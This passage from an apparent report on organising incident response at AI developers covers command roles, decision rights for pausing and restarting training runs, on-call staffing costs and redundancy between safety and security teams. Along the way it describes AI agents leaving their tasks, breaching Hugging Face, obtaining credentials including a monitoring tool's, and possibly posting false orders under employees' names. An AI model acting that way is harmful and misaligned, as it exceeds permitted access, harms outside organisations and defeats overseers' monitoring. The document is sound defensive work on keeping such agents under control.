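| First hour | Monitoring reviewer | Check the alert and page the others | Shift schedule |
| First hour | Incident commander | Direct the response and settle disagreements | On-call rota, with a deputy |
| First hour | Training-systems engineer | Stop the run and pause similar agents | On-call rota |
| First hour | Security engineer | Block the connection, revoke credentials and save logs | On-call rota |
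| First hour | Researcher for this run | Explain the agent's task and permitted access | Contact list for each run |
| First hour | Note-taker | Record times, decisions and open questions | On-call rota |
| First day | Contact for outside organisations | Find and warn the owner of the computer | On-call rota |
| First day | Lawyer | Check reporting duties and deadlines | On-call rota |
| First day | Alignment researcher | Examine the agent's behaviour and reasoning | Reserve list |
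| First day | Keeper of behaviour reports | Look for similar events elsewhere in the company | Permanent post |
| First day | Researchers for related runs | Check whether other agents did the same | Contact list for each run |
| First day | Press officer | Prepare accurate public information | On-call rota |
| First day | Relief commander and engineers | Take over with a written handover | Next people on the rota |
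| First day | Specialist in the affected system | Judge what damage the agent could have done | Chosen during the incident |

Only the last role must stay open until the incident. The specialist might be a hospital engineer, a banker or an expert in an obscure piece of software, depending on whose computer was involved. The company might also find it needs a particular researcher who has seen the same behaviour before. For everyone else, it can choose a named person or a rule for finding one in advance.

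The researcher responsible for the run joins in the first hour because she can tell the others what the agent should have been doing. If she doesn't answer, the training-systems engineer should pause the run without her, because a pause loses some computing time but an agent that is still active may be reaching more systems. Her explanation is essential later, when responders have to decide what went wrong in training and whether other runs have the same problem.

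Some people on the first-day list may have to join sooner. If the computer belongs to a hospital, or the agent may still have access to it, the contact for outside organisations should start work at once. The lawyer would also have to join immediately if there were a threat of death or serious injury, because of California's 24-hour deadline. The playbook can list these triggers so the commander doesn't have to remember them while trying to stop the agent.

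To fill the open place on the team, the company can keep a directory of who has worked on what, including past jobs outside AI. A researcher who once wrote hospital software may be more useful in a particular incident than the head of her department. Staff can check the entries during exercises by asking responders to find someone with an unusual skill and reach them by phone.

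## Who may give orders in a company with no chain of command

An incident commander chosen from an on-call rota will direct some people who are senior to her. She may have to tell a head of research that his most expensive training run is stopping, although she has no authority over him outside incidents. Unlike fire services and armies, most companies don't train their members to accept such orders.

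A company usually has no one who can give orders across departments at short notice. A head of research can tell anyone in his department to stop work, but if a security engineer and the owner of a training run disagree about stopping it, the most junior person with authority over both may be the chief executive.

Rank, expertise and temporary authority often belong to different people. Rank is a person's permanent position in the company, and it determines who sets budgets and priorities. Expertise is knowledge of the system that has gone wrong. Temporary authority is the right to direct other people's work until the incident closes. The head of research has rank and the engineer who built the training software has expertise, but neither is necessarily good at directing a dozen people in the middle of the night.

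In a company, an incident commander gets her temporary authority from the executives. Someone in charge of every department therefore has to announce it before an incident starts. Otherwise, she may lose it the first time a senior person disagrees with her.

### A system designed for wildfires

The best-known way of organising temporary authority is the Incident Command System, the standard set of roles and reporting lines that US emergency services use to run joint responses. In 1970, fires in California killed 16 people, destroyed 700 buildings and burned more than half a million acres in 13 days. FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System* says the fire agencies cooperated as well as they could, but poor communication and coordination hampered them. Congress funded the FIRESCOPE programme in 1971 to fix these problems. The US Forest Service's *Incident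 Command System (ICS)* adds that too many people had reported to one supervisor, and that each organisation had its own structure.

The agencies agreed on common terms and procedures in 1976 and used parts of the system on several wildfires in 1978. California's forestry department adopted it in 1980. These organisations wanted to cooperate and had public money for it, but they still took about ten years to settle who reports to whom.

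The system has five functions: command, operations (the work itself), planning, logistics, and finance and administration. The incident commander sets the objectives and keeps every job she has not delegated. A small fire may need only a commander and one crew, but as an incident grows, the commander can appoint people to lead the other four functions.

Span of control is the number of people who report to one person. O'Reilly's *Scaling the Incident Response*, a guide for software firms, puts the usual maximum at five to seven. If an AI agent reaches an outside system during training, a commander might have a manageable five people to direct in the first hour. By the end of the first day she could have 13 or more. She would then need to split them into, say, a containment group, an investigation group and a group for outside contacts, and deal only with the three group leaders and a note-taker.

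Unified command is used when several organisations are legally responsible for an incident, such as a fire that spreads from a national forest into a town. Their representatives agree on one set of objectives and one plan, and each organisation keeps its own authority. An AI developer seldom needs this among its own departments. If the heads of security and research commanded jointly, they could easily have the same disagreement that a commander is there to settle. Unified command matters more when responders come from several companies.

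Command is transferred openly and after a briefing, so a more senior person does not take charge merely by arriving at a fire.

### What software firms kept

Technology companies borrowed the system for computer failures. Google's *Managing Incidents* describes a version with a commander and leads for operations, communications and planning. Only the operations team may change the affected system. The chapter uses an imagined outage to show what this rule prevents. Everyone in the example is doing their job as they understand it, but vice-presidents pester the engineer working on the failure for an explanation and suggest irrelevant fixes. Then a colleague she has not spoken to makes his own change, and the remaining servers crash.

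PagerDuty, which sells software for alerting on-call staff, has published the rules it follows in its own incidents as *Incident Commander*. The commander outranks everyone on the call, whatever their normal position, and her decisions are final. An intern can do the job after training. The commander doesn't repair anything or read logs, and she doesn't need deep technical knowledge. She asks the experts what is wrong and what they could do about it, then chooses what to do. She gives each task to a named person with a time limit, and that person has to acknowledge it.

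The commander can remove anyone from the call, including the chief executive. If an executive starts giving orders, the commander asks, "Do you wish to take command?" The executive must then either take over as commander, with all the work that involves, or stop interrupting.

People need training to follow these rules. PagerDuty expects candidates for incident commander to have watched or taken part in at least two major responses. They follow a serving commander for a week, then run incidents for a week with that commander standing by. An AI developer with four serious incidents a year would need six months to offer a candidate two. Google warns that these skills fade quickly without use, and suggests using the same structure for ordinary changes that involve several teams or time zones. For example, a developer could put a commander in charge of moving a large training run to new machines.

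In Google's *Incident Response*, Arup Chakrabarti of PagerDuty explains that the firm began with a permanent, company-wide commander and changed its arrangements as it grew past 400 employees. Its commanders now take turns on a schedule. Having more than one commander allowed PagerDuty to replace the commander, along with the on-call engineers, every four hours during a ten-hour incident in October 2017, which let people rest and brought in new ideas.

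At Google, whoever declares an incident normally becomes its first commander. Google describes an outage in a service that runs customers' software. The on-call engineer in London declared an incident 25 minutes after she was paged, but she didn't set up a formal structure, and the first responders investigated separately. After about two and a half hours, with a dozen people in the channel and no cause found, she handed command to a colleague in Seattle who was more experienced at running incidents. He appointed leads and assigned people to each possible fix.

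The outage lasted six hours and 40 minutes, and 41 people eventually joined the discussion. The handover seems to have helped, but Google's review found that responders could have ended the outage more than two hours sooner with a tool that let them return everything to an earlier version without first learning the exact cause.

Google says managed incidents end faster in its experience, but it gives no comparison. Both companies are describing their own methods, and PagerDuty sells products for this work. Their accounts are good evidence that engineers will accept orders from a junior colleague, but weaker evidence of how much time this saves.

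Executives and responders both want the service back during an outage, but in a control incident responders may want to shut down something that executives badly want to keep running. According to the published accounts, PagerDuty's rules have worked where nobody had much reason to resist the commander's aim.

### What research on emergencies adds

In 2001, Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts examined whether a system with fixed roles and reporting lines is too rigid for unfamiliar incidents by studying a fire department that used the Incident Command System. They found that this very bureaucratic system could produce flexible and reliable temporary organisations. Commanders expanded the structure only as far as they needed and then dismantled it, and people changed roles. Decisions could move to whoever had the relevant expertise. Firefighters could also improvise within limits, and they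 worked hard to maintain a shared understanding of the fire.

This is encouraging for AI developers because it suggests a company can settle in advance who decides and still leave the decisions themselves open. But the study covers one fire department, whose members had trained for the same kind of work, so it can't show that researchers and security engineers would manage the same thing.

Moynihan (2008), in *The Network Governance of Crisis Response*, studies cases in which many organisations respond together. He argues that such a response is partly a network, whatever the official hierarchy, and that this fundamentally affects coordination, authority and trust. A commander from one agency can't simply order another agency to act. A single company has less of this problem, but an AI developer may also depend on a cloud provider or an outside security firm. The developer's incident commander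 can give orders to those firms' staff only if a contract or the staff's own managers allow it.

Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006) give the most sceptical assessment in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, which draws on nine disasters involving federal urban search and rescue teams. They found that the system worked best when its users belonged to a community, the demands were routine for them, and few new groups and improvised arrangements were emerging. They called it a partial solution and doubted that the federal government's plan to use it as a comprehensive principle for managing disasters would succeed as intended.

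AI developers meet these conditions only in part. A company's employees are a community of sorts, but an alignment researcher and a network engineer may never have met. Stopping an agent can become routine with practice, but working out why it left its task probably won't. The findings therefore support strict command for containment and looser arrangements for the investigation. Buck and colleagues extended their criticism to recovery and reconstruction. At an AI developer, recovery can last for weeks, and someone who commanded the first night well may not be suited to running it.

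### Plans without authority

A 2026 survey suggests that many companies with a response plan still expect trouble giving orders. The research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 600 senior security decision-makers in January and February for Sygnia, which sells incident response services. According to TechTarget's *The incident response mistake 73% of leaders make*, 99% of their organisations had a formal plan, but 73% would not be fully ready to carry it out if a major attack came the next day. The Hacker News reports that 90% expected difficulty coordinating the people involved, and that 75% agreed that delay or uncertainty about involving lawyers and communications staff slows decisions.

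Sygnia commissioned the survey and benefits if companies feel unprepared. "Fully ready" is also a high standard, and a sensible security chief might well say their company falls short of it. TechTarget plausibly concludes that the main thing companies lack is authority settled in advance, but the figures it gives cover readiness, coordination and executive involvement. They don't show how many companies lack written decision rights, which state who may take which decision and without whose approval.

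Respondents were also describing ordinary cyberattacks. Most companies have had years to practise for those, so confusion about authority is probably at least as common in AI incidents.

### What OpenAI changed after July

In its August 2026 report, OpenAI proposes to settle some of this for incidents in which models misbehave. The company will list behaviours that staff must escalate, such as attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and circumvention of another organisation's security controls. It will also set a required response for each severity level. Under such a list, the on-call staff who found the message board on June 27 would have had to escalate it whether or not it alarmed them.

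OpenAI is also setting thresholds for how soon to act on problems in training runs. Some behaviour will require immediate containment, and the company will correct less serious behaviour during the run or before the next one. This gives the researchers in charge of a run less room to argue that every problem can wait.

The reforms are less definite about who must act. The 30-minute rule gives the duty to pause to OpenAI's safety, security and research teams together rather than to one person, so each team could wait for another to do it. PagerDuty forbids its commanders to begin a request with "Can someone" for much the same reason. Paged staff at OpenAI can end an experiment, but the rule would work better if it named one person who must do so when the 30 minutes are up.

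The company also intends to clarify who has the authority to pause or end activity, isolate systems, impose other containment measures, notify affected organisations and approve a restart. These are the right decisions to list, but the August report does not assign them to particular posts.

OpenAI is working on software that would end a test if the people it pages do not respond within a short period. An agent would then not keep running for hours because an engineer slept through an alarm. However, the August plan mentions tests but not training runs, and automatic stops can fail, as one did in September. Someone therefore still needs the authority and the means to stop a run by hand.

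### Executives and deadlines

A commander is likely to face the same pressure for speed that, according to the New York Times, led OpenAI's executives to press on with tests before July. PagerDuty's approach is to ask an interfering executive whether they want to take command. That would make clear who was in charge, but it wouldn't keep the agent contained, because the executive could accept and order the run to continue.

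A developer can deal with this by making it easier to stop work than to restart it. An executive could still take command of the response, but could not end a pause without the agreement of someone responsible for safety.

Some objections from executives are reasonable. For example, pausing a run may break a promise to customers that the commander may not know about. She should hear this, preferably from one person who speaks for the executives, so that they don't each telephone her. But she should not have to debate how serious the incident is. PagerDuty bans that debate during a call. It treats an incident as the highest severity it might be and downgrades it later if necessary. This rule would suit AI developers, whose monitoring can grade an alert too low, as OpenAI's has.

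Nobody should command the response to an incident in a training run if their bonus or promotion depends on finishing that run. If the schedule assumes uninterrupted training, every pause will become an argument about the release date, so a developer that expects its staff to stop runs should schedule time for some pauses.

### When the stop was a mistake

Suppose a pause costs $200,000 in idle computers, and failing to stop a real incident would cost $10 million. If the pause would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real incident is above 2%, because 2% of $10 million is $200,000. If every alert carried a chance just above 2%, about 49 of every 50 pauses would turn out to have been unnecessary, which companies may find uncomfortable even though each decision to pause was correct.

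An engineer might see the same choice differently. Her colleagues will soon know if she stops the run needlessly, but if she lets it continue, nothing will go wrong 49 times in 50 and nobody will ask her why she did. She will therefore tend to wait for more evidence than the company should want. OpenAI has not disclosed whether such worries influenced the advice on June 27.

It helps to give responders permission to act. *Incident Roles*, by GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, tells its responders that they may always switch recently changed features back "without asking for permission and without hesitation". They must check some conditions before reversing a whole software release. GitLab thus gives the most freedom where a mistake is easiest to undo. Pausing a training run is fairly easy to undo if the software regularly saves the run's state, because the company then loses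 only the work since the last save and the time the computers stand idle.

The engineer also needs protection afterwards. A company can promise in writing not to punish anyone for a stop made in good faith, and can judge the decision by what she knew at the time. It can charge the cost to a central budget so that the research team doesn't resent her for spending its money. The head of that team should not write her next performance review. A default such as OpenAI's 30-minute rule may protect her even better, because she can point out that the rule required the pause.

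The promise should have limits and need not cover someone who ignores the procedure or stops a run to settle a quarrel. If false alarms become so frequent that staff stop taking alarms seriously, the company should improve its monitoring or make pauses less disruptive. Blaming the people on call would make the next person on call slower to act.

### Whether commanders should investigate

An incident commander who starts reading logs stops directing the response. The investigation group should read the logs and keep its observations separate from its interpretations. This is especially important early on, when the first explanation may be wrong, as it was at Hugging Face. The commander should make sure that nobody destroys evidence while repairing the machines.

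It is harder to decide who should be in charge once an incident is over. PagerDuty's commander assigned the review of the October 2017 failure to the on-call team responsible for the faulty service, and in Google's imagined example the engineers who fix the problem also begin the review. This seems sensible for a fault in a clock server, because these engineers know the system and can start while their memories are fresh.

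The July incident raised different questions: why on-call staff advised against stopping the test on June 27, who allowed testing to resume on July 7, and what they knew. The people who made those decisions should give evidence about them, but they are badly placed to judge whether the decisions were reasonable. Colleagues who report to the same executives may also find it awkward to conclude that an executive was at fault.

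OpenAI hired CrowdStrike and other advisers to check its key findings and suggest changes to its technology, policies and procedures. The company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board also reviewed the investigation and the remedies. Unlike the advisory group, the board committee is independent of management. METR's investigation did not cover the response process, and most of the public account of who decided what comes from OpenAI.

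A developer could split the review in two. The responders would reconstruct what the agents did, since they are best able to do so. A separate reviewer would examine the human decisions, with access to messages and call recordings. This reviewer should not have taken part in the response or report to anyone who did. An employee from another department could do this for a minor incident, but an outside investigator would be more credible if the incident harmed another organisation.

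Such a review might seem to conflict with the promise not to punish honest mistakes, since people may speak less freely to a stranger. The company can reduce this problem by telling staff at the start that the reviewer will recommend rule changes and will propose disciplinary action only if someone acted in bad faith.

### Three o'clock on a Sunday morning

Suppose monitoring raises a severe alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday because an agent in a training run seems to have reached a computer outside the company. The table shows one possible set of decision rights. The times are suggestions, except for the 30-minute limit, which follows OpenAI's rule.

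| Decision | Who may take it | Who must be told | Who may restart the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause this run | The monitoring reviewer or anyone on call, without approval; software, if nobody answers within 10 minutes | The commander at once, the run's owner within 15 minutes | After a false alarm, the commander and an on-call safety researcher together; after a real incident, the heads of research and safety together, in writing |
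| Pause similar runs | The commander, without approval | Their owners within 15 minutes, the head of research within an hour | The same people as for this run |
| Pause all work on the most capable models | A named executive, or the commander if the executive does not answer within 15 minutes | The chief executive at once | The chief executive and the head of safety together, in writing |
| Let this run continue | The commander and an on-call safety researcher together, within 30 minutes | The head of safety by noon, with written reasons | Anyone on call may still pause it |

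The reviewer pages the commander and the training-systems engineer at 3:02. The engineer wakes up and pauses the run at 3:08. At 3:15 the commander reaches the run's owner, who is annoyed because the model is due for release in nine days. The owner can explain what the agent was supposed to do, but he can't veto the pause.

If he shows that the outside computer was an approved company service, the commander and the safety researcher can restart the run at 3:30. The company will have lost 22 minutes of training and any work the software had not saved. If he can't, the run stays paused, and on Monday the heads of research and safety begin the checks that US agencies recommended in October. A vice-president who joins at 3:40 may take command, but she still needs the head of safety's signature to restart the run.

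Companies are most likely to leave out the last row of the table. Decision rights usually cover dramatic steps such as shutting something down, but on June 27 the important decision at OpenAI was to carry on. OpenAI says on-call staff "advised" that a stop was not required. That wording leaves open who, if anyone, made the decision. Under the rules in the table, two people would have had to put their names to it, and the head of safety would have read their reasons the same day.

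Before letting an agent continue, the commander should ask each specialist by name instead of asking the group for objections. PagerDuty's commanders ask whether anyone has a strong objection to a plan and treat silence as consent. This is quick, and it works well for a plan to stop something. But when the plan is to let an agent continue, a junior researcher with a vague worry might say nothing, and her worry could be the most useful information on the call.

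The strict rules for restarting are useful because people can fix the visible problem during a pause and mistake it for the whole problem, as OpenAI's responders did in early July. Google made a similar mistake in 2017 with a faulty update to its smart speaker. According to Google, a developer noticed strange traffic on May 22 and halted the release, which had reached a quarter of users. The team linked the traffic to a known bug and resumed the release, but that bug was not the main cause. By June 3 the update had reached everyone, and users lost half their requests over the weekend. Google concluded that it should have kept the release on hold until it understood the cause.

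A small developer may not have enough people to fill every post in the table. It can combine some posts, but it should still involve the second person in a restart or a decision to continue, and that person should not work on the run. A board member or an outside adviser could fill that role if the company has nobody suitable.

Responders must also be sure that an order comes from the person whose name is on it. OpenAI reports that its agents obtained working credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging system in July. Depending on their permissions, such credentials might let an agent post messages under an employee's name. A false order to restart a run could set the agent running again, which is worse than the computing time lost to a false order to pause. The training-systems engineer should therefore restart a run only after telephoning both people who approved the restart, on numbers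 she had before the incident began.

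## What readiness costs, and when a second team helps

Rules for handling an alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday only work if the company pays someone to answer it. Filling one position at all hours takes 168/40 = 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks. If a fifth of their paid time goes to leave and training, each person covers only 32 hours a week, and the position needs 168/32 = 5.25 people. A developer that wanted a monitoring reviewer, an incident commander, a training-systems engineer and a security engineer awake at every hour would have to employ 21 people, who would have no incident to handle on most nights.

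### Paying people to be reachable

An on-call rota is much cheaper because its members can sleep. Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter in the company's first book on running reliable services, limits engineers to a quarter of their time on call. Google usually has two people on call at once, a primary and a secondary, so a team at a single site needs at least eight engineers, each on call one week in four. If the team is split between two sites in different time zones, Google wants at least six engineers at each so that nobody has to work nights.

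Google's *On-Call*, from a later workbook, sets the bare minimum at eight engineers for a single site, or five per site for several. It adds one spare engineer per site, making nine or six, in case someone burns out or has to stop for personal reasons. A company can't quickly replace someone who stops, since most of Google's reliability teams expect new hires to take three to nine months to be ready for on-call work.

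These limits are stricter than a rotation of one week in three. A developer with four people on call at any time would need 16 engineers to meet Google's standard, instead of 12. A second site would help with nights but not weekends. OpenAI's alert on July 19 came at 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco and 1:03 p.m. in London, but it was Sunday in both cities.

Google's engineers typically put project work aside while they are on call. Eight engineers who each spend a quarter of their time on call therefore do the equivalent of two full-time jobs, and together they cover two positions around the clock. Covering both positions with people who are awake for the whole shift would take 10.5 full-time engineers. Google also compensates engineers for nights and weekends with time off or cash, which it caps so that nobody takes on too many shifts for the money.

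The company accepts a slower start in return for the saving. Google's typical response times are five minutes for urgent systems and 30 minutes for others. An engineer with 30 minutes to respond can run a quick errand, while one with five minutes has to stay near a charged laptop. OpenAI's 30-minute rule requires a rota like Google's five-minute one, because an engineer who spends half an hour getting home has no time left to look at the alert.

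Between incidents, a retainer costs less than either arrangement because the outside firm's staff are working for other clients. It can replace some of the investigators a company would otherwise employ, but probably not the engineer who stops the run.

| Arrangement | People | Working time it uses | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seat filled at all hours | 5.25, so six in practice | 5.25 full-time jobs | At once |
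| Two people on call, one site | 8, or 9 with a spare | About 2 full-time jobs | Within 5 to 30 minutes |
| Two people on call, two sites | 10, or 12 with spares | About 2 full-time jobs | Within 5 to 30 minutes, with no night shifts |
| Retainer | An employee who can authorise the firm to act | Little until an incident | Whenever the contract requires |

### Too many alerts, or too few

Google finds that an incident takes an engineer six hours on average, including the review and repairs afterwards, so it allows at most two in a 12-hour shift. A control incident can last for weeks, so an on-call engineer at an AI developer needs someone to hand the case to; otherwise she can't return to the on-call rota until the incident ends.

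False alarms are a separate burden. If a developer pauses a run whenever the chance of a real incident is just above 2%, it could see 50 alerts for each real incident. With four real incidents a year, that makes 200 alerts, or about four a week. The workload is bearable, since Google's limit would allow 28 a week, but engineers can learn to dismiss alerts. Google warns that when an alert goes off for the fourth time in a week, and the first three had the same outside cause, it is extremely tempting to assume the fourth does too. In one of its examples, an engineer on a rota of 30 glances at the subject lines and ignores anything that looks like a duplicate.

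Heavier incident loads drive people away. Google describes a hypothetical team that planned for two incidents per shift and regularly got five. Some of its engineers left for quieter teams. Those who stayed had time to suppress each problem but rarely to find its cause, so the same problems could return.

Fixing a bad alert often takes less work than continuing to answer it. In Google's example, the repair takes 120 hours and answering each page takes four, so 30 pages take as much work as the repair. An AI developer that gets four pages a week would reach 30 in about two months if they all had the same cause.

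Quiet periods cause the opposite problem. Engineers who rarely deal with a live system become overconfident or underconfident, and discover what they have forgotten only when something breaks. Google wants each engineer on call at least once or twice a quarter, but even engineers who are regularly on call may rarely handle an incident. With four real incidents a year and two of eight engineers on duty each time, the average engineer would see the start of one a year.

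A full-time desk doesn't solve this. If 5.25 people share one seat, each will be on duty for the start of fewer than one incident a year. They do have more time to practise. Google runs role-playing exercises based on recent failures and an annual multi-day test that includes practical drills. Full-time responders at an AI developer would need similar exercises to justify expecting them to do better than a rota.

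### A break-even rule

A standing team pays for itself when:

yearly cost < incidents per year × hours saved per incident × loss per hour

Suppose a team costs $3 million a year, enough to keep one seat filled at all hours if each person costs about $570,000. If the team responds to five incidents a year and ends each one four hours sooner, the company breaks even when an incident costs it $3 million / (5 × 4) = $150,000 an hour. All these figures are invented, and the cost per person in particular could be far off.

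That calculation compares the full-time team with having no prepared responders, but developers rarely face that choice. Suppose a rota costs $1.5 million and saves three of the four hours per incident. It breaks even when an hour of delay loses $100,000. Replacing it with the full-time team costs another $1.5 million and saves one more hour per incident, which is worthwhile only if the loss exceeds $300,000 an hour. At $200,000 an hour, the full-time team saves more than it costs, but the rota has a larger net saving.

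The loss per hour also varies during an incident. On July 19, stopping the agents within two and a half hours of the alert would have protected 956 secrets, and stopping them ten minutes later would have protected none. Agents can also do damage quickly. People who spoke to Business Standard said even a talented human hacker would typically need a couple of weeks for an attack like the one on Hugging Face. If agents do two weeks' damage in half a day, each hour of delay allows 28 times as much damage as it would with a human hacker, and an average hourly loss taken from older incidents will be much too low.

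Rare catastrophes make the rule even less reliable. Suppose ordinary incidents cost $50,000 an hour, so that the $3 million team saves $1 million a year on them. Suppose also that a tiny fraction of incidents would cause a $10 billion loss that the team could prevent. With five incidents a year, the team is worth having if that fraction is above one in 25,000, the point at which preventing catastrophes saves an expected $2 million a year. At that rate, the company would wait 5,000 years on average for its first catastrophe. The company can't work out from its own records whether the true fraction is one in 5,000, which would make the team a bargain, or one in 100,000, which would make it a waste of money.

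The company may also leave out losses that fall on others. If an incident costs $200,000 an hour but outsiders bear $120,000 of it, the developer counts only $80,000 and would not pay even for the rota. In July, Hugging Face had to rebuild its machines and replace its credentials, but OpenAI would count that work only if it expected to pay for it. This is a reason for regulators or courts to make developers bear such costs, and for developers not to treat a failed break-even test as proof that they don't need a team.

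The rule is still useful for frequent, fairly small incidents, and for finding out which assumption people disagree about. For a catastrophe, deciding how much to spend on readiness is like deciding how much insurance to buy.

### Sharing a crew

Companies can reduce the cost by paying for a crew together. This works less well the more often two of them need it at once. Agner Erlang, a Danish engineer, worked out a formula for the same problem in telephone exchanges, where a call fails if every line is busy.

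Suppose six firms each have four incidents a year, starting at random and independently. Each incident occupies a crew for five days, and a firm that finds every crew busy gets no help. Let A be the average number of crews that would be in use if there were always enough. For one firm, A = 4 × 5/365 = 0.055. For all six, it is 0.329.

With one crew, the share of calls that arrive while it is busy is A/(1 + A). With two crews, the share that arrive while both are busy is (A²/2)/(1 + A + A²/2). Each further crew adds another term of the same kind.

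| Arrangement | Crews to pay for | Calls that find every crew busy | Unanswered calls a year, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm has its own crew | 6 | 5.2% | 1.2 |
| One shared crew | 1 | 24.7% | 5.9 |
| Two shared crews | 2 | 3.9% | 0.9 |
| Three shared crews | 3 | 0.4% | 0.1 |

A single shared crew would be cheap but would miss a quarter of the calls. Two shared crews would miss slightly fewer calls than six separate ones, with a third of the staff, because a firm could call the second crew when the first was busy. With a third shared crew, only about one call every ten years would go unanswered.

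Longer incidents weaken the result but don't overturn it. OpenAI's recovery from the July incident was still incomplete after five weeks. If every incident kept a crew busy for 35 days, a firm's own crew would miss 27.7% of its calls and two shared crews would miss 44.5%. The firms would need three shared crews to do as well as they could separately, which is still half as many crews.

The calculation depends much more heavily on the incidents being independent. Suppose the six firms use the same software, and a flaw in it causes incidents at all of them on the same day. Two shared crews could help only two firms, whereas if each firm had its own crew, nearly all of them would get help. Pooling loses its advantage even if only one of each firm's four yearly incidents comes from a shared flaw, because two shared crews would then miss about a fifth of all calls, four times the share that the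 firms' own crews would miss.

AI developers have reason to expect such clusters because they use some of the same open-source software and train agents in similar ways. They can also discover old incidents around the same time. Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. If four other companies had done the same and found incidents, a shared crew would have had five clients in a week.

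One event can also produce two calls for help. The timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) shows Hugging Face and OpenAI working on the same breach for different reasons until July 20. If both had called the same crew, it could have spotted the connection. If they had called different crews, one event would have tied up the whole pool of crews.

Firms that share an incident response team should agree beforehand who gets help first. Each should also keep enough staff to stop its own AI agents, because delaying containment is riskier than delaying the investigation.

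### The case for overlap

*Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), by Martin Landau of the City University of New York, defends duplication that looks like waste to anyone trying to keep a budget down, such as a second team that does the same work. It opens with an airliner that had a faulty rudder. The pilot landed safely by compensating with other features of the aircraft, and Landau describes a commercial airliner as "a very redundant system".

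Landau argued that an organisation with no duplication, which public administrators at the time considered ideal, is reliable only if each of its parts is. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on his ideas, gives the example of a process with 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time. The whole process succeeds only 36.6% of the time. Adding spare parts increases reliability faster than it increases cost. If one monitor misses one in 10 incidents, two independent monitors both miss one in 100, and three all miss one in 1,000.

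In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he also argues that an organisation without overlap, with only the minimum number of parts, could not detect error. Something like this happened at OpenAI on June 27, when on-call staff advised against stopping the test and, as far as the published account shows, nobody else examined the same evidence and reached a separate view.

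The pilot in Landau's story had no second rudder, so he used parts of the aircraft that normally did something else. A developer can similarly have its safety and security teams back each other up. Because they know different things, one may find what the other overlooks. Two identical security teams would cost as much and probably have more mistakes in common.

### Sagan's objections

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) gave three reasons why adding people can make a system less safe. He wrote it after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites.

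His first objection concerns common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once. An extra component can introduce such a cause. A second aircraft engine is useful if the first one stops, but it could also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Similarly, a new guard could be working for the attackers. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, describes a DC-10 airliner whose three hydraulic lines all ran through the part of the fuselage that an accident destroyed.

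The second is shirking, where people take less care if they believe somebody else will also check. More than 100 people took part in reviews of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the fault, though he cannot prove it.

Sagan's third objection is that people who feel safer become overconfident and take bigger risks. A head of research who knows that two teams are watching might approve a test that he would otherwise postpone. Norman adds that dedicated workers get round any safety measure that stops them from doing their jobs, so researchers may learn to avoid asking for a second approval if it takes three days.

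None of this measures how strong the effects are. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, pointed out that there were no public data on this, and that Sagan's results changed greatly under milder assumptions. In Sagan's model of shirking, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead tried lowering it by 15% or 5% of its current value. The same three assumptions can be applied to teams that examine the same alert and otherwise fail independently.

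| Teams | Each loses 15 points per added team | Each loses 15% per added team | Each loses 5% per added team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second team helps under all three assumptions. The results differ for a third team, and by the sixth they have nothing in common. Most AI developers are choosing between one team and two, so for them shirking is a reason to organise the second team carefully, but only a weak reason not to have one.

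Common causes of failure are more worrying. Suppose each team misses 25% of incidents, and in 5% of all incidents something prevents every team from seeing the problem. Two teams would then both miss about 9% of incidents, instead of the 6% expected if their misses were independent, and adding more teams could not bring the figure below 5%.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's objections with a computer simulation of a guard force. Common-cause failure could make security worse, and shirking added to the harm. The harm came partly from a vicious circle in which managers reacted to falling security by hiring more guards than they could supervise, making it easier for attackers to get someone inside. Overconfidence did no harm by itself, but it left the system vulnerable to common-cause failure. Ghaffarzadegan built the model mostly from Sagan's hypotheses, so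 it shows that they are coherent but gives little evidence of how often these problems occur.

Bunn also saw advantages in numbers that Sagan had left out. A larger force can require two people for any critical action, which makes a single traitor less dangerous. An AI developer gets the same protection by requiring two people to approve a restart, but only if it has two suitable people available.

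### Safety and security teams side by side

George Apostolakis, one of Sagan's critics, doubted whether extra guards count as redundancy, because each guard may not be able to perform the required function. An AI developer can usefully test its backup teams by the same standard. A security team that can't recognise deception by a model can still back up the safety team in stopping a run, but not in judging the model's behaviour.

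The two teams also need separate ways of finding out what is happening. If both rely on one monitoring tool, an agent that gets hold of the tool's credentials, as OpenAI's agent did in July, could mislead both. Reporting to the same executive can create a similar weakness if that executive wants the test to continue.

Whether a second team reduces the danger depends on what the company does when the teams disagree. Suppose each team, working independently, misses 25% of real incidents and wrongly stops 10% of harmless runs. If either can order a stop, they miss about 6% of incidents and wrongly stop 19% of harmless runs. If both must agree to stop, they wrongly stop only 1% of harmless runs but miss 44% of incidents, far more than the 25% one team would miss. A developer should therefore let either team pause a run and require both to approve a restart.

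To limit shirking, each team can write down its judgement before it sees the other's. One named person should still have the duty to act. Managers can guard against overconfidence by assessing a proposed test as if the second team did not exist.

A company doesn't have to keep a second team on duty at all hours to get much of this benefit. The safety team could give a second opinion only when on-call security staff want to let an agent continue. Bunn recommended using exercises designed by people outside a guard force to measure how the force's size affects its performance. A developer could do something similar fairly cheaply by planting harmless test alerts and recording how many one team catches alone and how many both teams catch together.

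### Outside responders as a backup

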